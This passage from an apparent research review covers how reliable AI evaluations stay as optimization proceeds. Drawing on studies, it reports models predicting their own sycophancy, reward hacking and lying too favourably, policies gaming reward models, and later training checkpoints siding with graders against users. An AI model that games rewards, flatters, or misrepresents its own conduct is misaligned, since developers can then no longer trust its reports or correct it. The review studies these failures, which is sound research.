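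Reinforcement learning avoided this problem. Over three training runs on mathematics, Qwen3-4B kept all of its problem-solving ability, and the F1 score of its decisions, averaged over the two options, rose from 0.51 to 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a probe given only the question. The trained decisions also transferred to the other subjects and datasets tested.

In another comparison, the trained model scored 0.80, while sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed scored 0.78 without any training. Similarly, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a score based on differences between sampled answers can match abstention training. The trained model does have the advantage of deciding without first writing five solutions. But these were exam-style questions, and nobody knows whether the same training would fix agents' overconfidence on long tasks.

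### Predicting conduct

Knowing how one will behave is different from knowing what one can do. A developer might ask a model whether it would give in to a user who wrongly insists it has made a mistake, or cheat on a test. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared such self-predictions with behaviour in nine evaluations, on topics such as sycophancy, reward hacking and lying under pressure.

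Each evaluation had many conditions. In the sycophancy test, each condition was an exam subject, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when challenged. They then asked the model to predict this rate. Good predictions would be highest for the subjects where the model gave in most often. The researchers tested six small and medium-sized models, and they tested three frontier models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

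For the most important comparison, the researchers asked for the same rates for "capable AI agents in general" instead of for the model itself. They also tried predicting each model from other models.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Its prediction about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
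| Its prediction about itself, after seeing the test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about AI agents in general, after seeing the test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Showing a model the exact questions helped, but asking about the model itself did not. Other models' predictions did well partly because they were averaged, which reduces noise. A fairer comparison tests each model's predictions separately against its own behaviour and against each other model's. The correlations were 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models', so the predictions contained almost no information specific to the model.

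Models' predictions about themselves were also too favourable. For harmful behaviours, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, so a model's statement that it would never do something should not reassure a developer.

Frontier models were not detectably better at predicting themselves, though the data can't rule out a small improvement. Training models on records of their own behaviour helped with narrow predictions. It also changed the behaviour, so a trained model's predictions partly described how it behaved before the training.

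Blandfort and Pawar suggest why conduct is harder for a model to report than factual knowledge. When a model processes a question about a birth year, the activations that produce the answer can also show whether the model has learned the answer. A tendency to give in to pressure in 30% of cases exists only across many situations, so no single set of activations has to represent it. If this is right, a probe might still detect misconduct when it occurs, but asking the model about it beforehand would reveal little.

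When models behave alike, other models' behaviour can replace a model's predictions about itself. In the reward-hacking evaluation, other models' measured behaviour predicted a model's own with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.29 for the model's prediction after it had seen the questions. But in one test of policy violations by agents, models differed so much that their average behaviour had no predictive value, and none of the 15 methods had a correlation above 0.24. For that kind of conduct, a developer has to test the model itself in the situations that matter, and the results are reliable only if the model doesn't behave differently because it recognizes the test.

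## Does a measured boundary still hold when an optimizer works against it?

A developer measures a reliability boundary on the inputs she has, but the optimizer then selects other inputs and adapts to the limits she sets. If it trains a policy, it also changes how that policy tends to behave. Whether the old measurement still applies is easiest to study in design problems, such as the search for new proteins or materials. There, a learned model predicts how good each candidate is, an optimizer searches for high predictions, and a laboratory can test the candidates it finds.

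A model's high overall accuracy gives little assurance that an optimizer using it will find a good candidate. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) proves that a model can explain almost all the variation among candidates and still rank the worst one first. Suppose 1,000 candidates have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model predicts all of them perfectly except the worst, which it scores just above 1. The model explains 98.8% of the variation, yet a search for the highest prediction returns the worst candidate. The paper also proves that two models can have the same mean squared error even though one leads to the best possible choice and the other to the worst.

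### Lowering the scores that a search can reach

One remedy is to run the optimizer's search while the model is still in training. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, start from designs in the training data and follow the gradient of the model's prediction upwards for 50 steps. They then train the model to give lower predictions at the points this search reaches. The model f̂ minimizes

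$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{search}}[\hat f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\hat f(x)]\Big).$$

The first term fits the measured values y. The second lowers predictions at the points the search found and raises them on the data, so that the model's predictions do not become too low everywhere. The search repeats throughout training, so if the model loses one inflated peak, the next search can find another.

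Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, including a smooth true function and a large enough α, the average prediction at the points the search finds is no higher than the average true value. The final optimizer also takes 50 steps, which keeps it within the region where training lowered the predictions.

Across seven design tasks, gradient search against the conservative model had an average normalized score of 0.985, compared with 0.750 against an ordinary model and 0.852 against the average of an ensemble. The gain varied by task. On the task of designing a simulated four-legged robot's body, the search against an ordinary model ended with a score of 0.293, well below the best design in the data (0.565). On a task with short DNA sequences, the ordinary model did slightly better than the conservative one. The conservative model was best or tied for best on four of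 the seven tasks, and one rival method matched that count.

This boundary holds for a particular optimizer. Trabucco and colleagues found that results stayed stable when they varied the number of steps, but the proof does not cover a longer search. A different kind of search could also reach points that training never penalized.

### Reweighting by the selection rule

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and adjust its error margins to account for how the optimizer selects inputs. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call the underlying problem feedback covariate shift. A model learns from measured proteins, and a design rule uses it to choose new ones, so the new proteins depend on the training data. The true value of the predicted property stays the same for any given protein.

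Ordinary conformal prediction, which is closely related to conformal risk control, records the model's errors on held-out proteins and makes each interval wide enough to include 90% of them. This works if the new proteins come from the same source. If they come from a design rule, each held-out protein needs a weight,

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{design}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)},$$

which is how many times likelier the rule makes that protein. The interval must then include 90% of the total weight.

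Suppose 950 of 1,000 held-out proteins have errors below 1, and the other 50 have high predictions and errors spread evenly between 2 and 3. The ordinary 90% interval is the prediction plus or minus a little under 1. If the design rule makes proteins with high predictions ten times as likely, they become half of all designs. The ordinary interval then misses all of them and contains the true value less than half of the time. With the weights, the interval widens to about ±2.8 and again contains the true value 90% of the time.

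When data are too scarce to hold any out, the calculation is harder, because a different training set would have produced a different design rule. For each training protein, Fannjiang and colleagues calculate how likely the rule would have been to select it if the model had been trained without that protein. They prove that the resulting intervals contain the true value at least 90% of the time on average, for any prediction method and any amount of data.

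The test used 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all of which had laboratory measurements. The model trained on between 96 and 384 of them, and a setting λ controlled how strongly the design rule favoured high predictions. Across 2,000 trials per setting, the 90% intervals contained the measured value about 90% to 92% of the time, even at the highest λ. But the intervals widened as λ rose, and with little training data many spanned the entire range of possible brightness.

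The interval widths showed when to stop increasing λ. For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but above λ = 2, designs became less likely to have an interval entirely above the brightness of an existing parent protein. A developer who looked only at predictions would have seen no reason to stop there. For blue fluorescence, stronger selection continued to help up to λ = 6, the highest value tested.

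A second experiment used a neural network and more than eight million variants of a viral shell protein. The intervals again contained the true value about 90% of the time. Almost none were infinitely wide up to λ = 4, but more than 17% were at λ = 7. An infinite interval always contains the true value, so the guarantee still held but was uninformative for those designs.

### How much selection the data can support

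Infinite intervals appear because the new design's error is unknown, so the method has to allow for an error of any size. If the new design has more than 10% of the total weight, no finite interval can include 90% of that weight.

With 1,000 held-out cases, the weights add up to about 1,000 because they average 1. A design that the rule has made 50 times as likely then carries 50/1,050 of the total weight, or about 5%, and gets a finite interval. A design made 200 times as likely carries 17% and gets an infinite interval. For 90% intervals, the limit is 10% of the total, which a design reaches when it is about 111 times as likely. Best-of-n makes the reference policy's top-ranked answers n times as likely, so 1,000 labelled answers could support 90% intervals for the best of about 111 candidates. Ten times as many labels would support ten times as many candidates.

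Reinforcement learning can go much further than that. If a policy has a KL divergence of 20 nats from the reference policy, its answers are typically about 500 million (e²⁰) times as likely as under the reference policy. Reweighting then gives almost no information about them. The developer could reweight by broader features instead, such as an answer's length and score, but she would have to assume that the errors depend only on those features.

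The developer also has to know the weights. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) points out that many design algorithms don't provide the probability of producing a given design. She can estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish designs from training data, generating as many designs as she needs, but the guarantee is then only approximate.

Fannjiang and Park (2025), in *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design*, use the same weights to choose among design settings before anyone makes the designs. The developer first defines success, for example as at least 10% of the designs beating a natural protein. For each setting, the method estimates the success rate from the model's predictions, corrects it with reweighted held-out labels, and tests whether the evidence could be due to chance. To limit the risk of approving any bad setting to 5% across 20 settings,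 it tests each one at the 0.25% level. If no setting passes, it approves none. The guarantee requires known weights, but in simulated protein and RNA tasks the method still frequently chose successful settings with estimated weights.

These corrections apply to a single round of selection, but developers often measure the new designs, retrain the model and search again. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove that conformal prediction can in theory handle any such sequence. The general calculation is impractical, but they derive workable versions for several kinds of feedback between a model and the data it collects.

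### Choosing how far a policy may move

An interval describes the designs that a fixed rule produces. If the developer uses the intervals to choose the rule, she reintroduces the winner's curse, because she has often underestimated the risk of the boldest rule that looks safe. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) includes this choice in the calibration.

The method starts from a safe policy and an optimized one. It caps the optimized policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the safe policy takes actions A, B and C with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, while the optimized policy takes them with probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%. With β = 2, the resulting policy takes them with probabilities of 33%, 60% and 7%.

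To choose β, the program starts with a value small enough that the mixture equals the safe policy, then raises it step by step. At each step, it estimates the failure rate from the safe policy's labelled actions, reweighted for the new mixture, and adds an allowance in case the next action is a failure. It chooses the last value before this total first exceeds the developer's limit, even if some larger value would bring the total back under the limit.

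The allowance gives some protection against flaws that nobody has seen. In the toy system where one answer in 1,000 has a hidden flaw, a sample of 1,000 labelled answers contains no flawed one 37% of the time. If the developer accepts 5% bad answers and the optimizer raises only the probability of flawed ones, the allowance alone would, with exact weights, stop it from making any answer more than about 50 times as likely. Flawed answers would then be 5% of the output, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000. If the sample contained one flawed answer, the limit would be about 26 times.

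Prinster and colleagues prove that the average failure rate exceeds the limit by at most a small amount, which depends on how much the chosen β would change if one labelled case were different. But computing the exact weights takes too much computation, so the program approximates them. It also estimates the largest weight from samples, so the allowance might not cover a rare answer with a very large weight. The guarantee applies only to the average over situations, and only if the mix of situations does not change.

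In a simulated biological sequence design task, a small language model proposed sequences over many rounds, learning from each round's results. Without a limit on the failure rate, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for valid sequences. With a limit, the failure rate stayed under control, and limits above 60% led to slightly better designs, probably because the search wasted fewer attempts. Those limits are far too lax for most safety purposes, but the result shows that a calibrated limit need not reduce performance.

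### Does a conservative start protect later training?

Developers often train a language model in stages. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that keeping the policy close to the reference policy during a first stage on fixed preference data made later reinforcement learning less safe. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization, using a weak, medium or strong pull towards the reference policy. They then optimized each version against an ensemble of three small reward models and checked its answers to school mathematics problems.

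The measure of damage adds up the amounts by which proxy reward grew more than true reward. It was 31.1 after the least conservative start, 43.0 after the medium one and 145.8 after the most conservative. The most conservative policy's answers were the closest to the reward models' training data, yet the reward models disagreed about them the most.

The evidence for a general effect is weak. Sahoo and colleagues report no repeat runs, and three unrelated results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The setting that made the first stage more conservative also increased the penalty for drift in the second stage, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. The damage measure divides each reward by its starting value, so it is unstable when that value is near zero, which may be why the gap in one run reached −3 million.

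The proposed explanation also has problems. According to it, conservative training makes a policy's answers less varied, which leaves the optimizer few ways to improve except by exploiting errors. But the three starting policies had almost the same entropy, a measure of variety, at 0.81 to 0.82. The paper's proof also implies that entropy rises with conservatism, which contradicts the proposition it is supposed to establish.

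Even so, the experiment tests whether optimization that starts from a safe point stays safe, which developers should not assume. Something also has to constrain the optimization while it runs. Dai and colleagues' method, for example, discouraged unsupported answers throughout reinforcement learning.

### Updating the evaluator as the policy moves

If the policy keeps leaving the region where the reward model is reliable, the developer can shift that region to follow the policy. Iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback does this by periodically collecting new judgments on the current policy's answers, retraining the reward model on them and then continuing to optimize.

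Labelling the winners of a search, as in the toy system, exposes a flaw much sooner than labelling random answers. Among 100 winners from searches of 50 candidates, the developer should see the one-in-1,000 flaw about five times, and retraining might then remove it. But a second flaw that affects one answer in 100,000 would appear in only 0.05% of those winners. It would reach the first flaw's rate of about 5% only if the search grew to about 5,000 candidates. Each round of labelling therefore checks the reward model only at the current optimization strength, and the developer has to label again before she increases it.

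New labels cost money, and Huang and colleagues, whose reward model uses the policy's hidden states as input, consider full retraining in every round too computationally demanding. They make smaller updates without new labels by taking the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and training the reward model to prefer the one it already scored higher. On a dialogue benchmark, this raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points with little extra computation. However, if an exploit has the highest score, the update strengthens the reward model's preference for it. Updating can help the evaluator keep up with a changing policy, but the evaluator's own errors can't be identified without outside information.

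*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises the whole scoring system during training on writing and roleplay tasks, where a language model scores answers against written criteria. After every five training steps, another model inspects recent answers and their scores for failures. It can propose changes to the criteria, the way they turn into points, or the way several scores combine. The program rescores the same answers under each proposal and adopts a change only if it fixes the failure without spoiling scores that were already sensible.

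The table compares this with fixed scoring systems and with systems that update only their criteria. Quality averages the verdicts of three language models that were not used in training. The hacking rate is the share of answers that match exploits the researchers defined beforehand and kept hidden from the model that proposed the changes.

| Scoring system | Writing quality | Writing hacking rate | Roleplay quality | Roleplay hacking rate |
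|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| Same fixed criteria for each task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Fixed criteria for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| Criteria added during training | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| Criteria from comparing answers | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
| Whole system revised (EvoRS) | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

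In roleplay, every other system made the policy worse than it had been before training. The gain in writing was small.

The most informative result comes from a policy trained from the start with the final version of the scoring system, which included every fix found along the way. Its roleplay quality was 5.1 points lower than that of a policy whose scoring system changed during training. A scoring system that suits a policy late in training apparently does not suit it earlier, so a single measurement, however thorough, cannot settle where an evaluator is reliable.

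Li and colleagues acknowledge that repeated diagnosis and testing add overhead to training. The method also can't guarantee that a change will hold up, because it tests the change on answers from the policy before that policy trains for another five steps. And because language models do the scoring, propose the changes and evaluate the final quality, they could all share an error that the process never corrects.

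### When training changes what the policy pursues

So far, the policy has moved to new answers while the developer's picture of its aims stayed the same. Reinforcement learning can also change the aims themselves. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

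A developer might test an early version of a model, find that it usually does what users want when the grader disagrees, and record this as part of its boundary of intended behaviour. That result may be too favourable for a later version, even with the same reward model and test questions, so she would have to repeat the test as training continues. Because the experiment followed a single run, it does not show how fast the change happens in other models or whether safety training would prevent it.

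*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) models mathematically how traits spread during reinforcement learning. The model predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if training moves from 10 environments to 100 with the same total number of attempts, a trick that works in only one environment gets a tenth as much practice, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can succeed in all 100.

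If the prediction is right, a boundary measured after narrow training may not hold after broader training. Developers usually add variety to make a model more reliable on unfamiliar tasks, but the variety might make the model more inclined to please the grader while also making it more competent. This prediction comes from a model of training and still needs testing on real runs that differ only in their variety.

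A developer's warning signals can become outdated too. Training a policy against a detector can weaken the detector, so its earlier success rate may no longer apply.

### Testing the guarantee at every stage

A developer could settle the dispute by fixing a guarantee in advance, such as that at most 5% of accepted answers will be bad, and checking it at each stage of optimization. At each stage, people would label a new random sample of the current policy's accepted answers. With 300 labels per stage, a 5% error rate would produce about 15 errors, give or take 4. If the true rate had risen to 10%, there would be about 30, which chance could hardly explain. Ten stages would take 3,000 labels.

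The developer would have to keep the fresh labels out of training until she had finished each check. She could then run the same test, with the same labelling budget, on a boundary measured once, a boundary reweighted for the current policy, and an evaluator that she updates along the way. She would also need to count how many answers each method still accepts, since a method can keep its guarantee by rejecting nearly everything, just as the protein intervals kept theirs by becoming infinitely wide.

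The protein experiments come close to this design, because they compared the intervals with real measurements at every level of selection. For language models, Li and colleagues checked at several points in training whether their rewards agreed with blind rankings of the answers, but they had no guarantee to test. People's judgments are a less reliable standard than a protein's brightness. If a policy learns to write answers that persuade people without being right, the guarantee could fail and still appear to hold when the same people label new answers. Such a test should therefore begin with tasks where a program or an experiment can check the answers.
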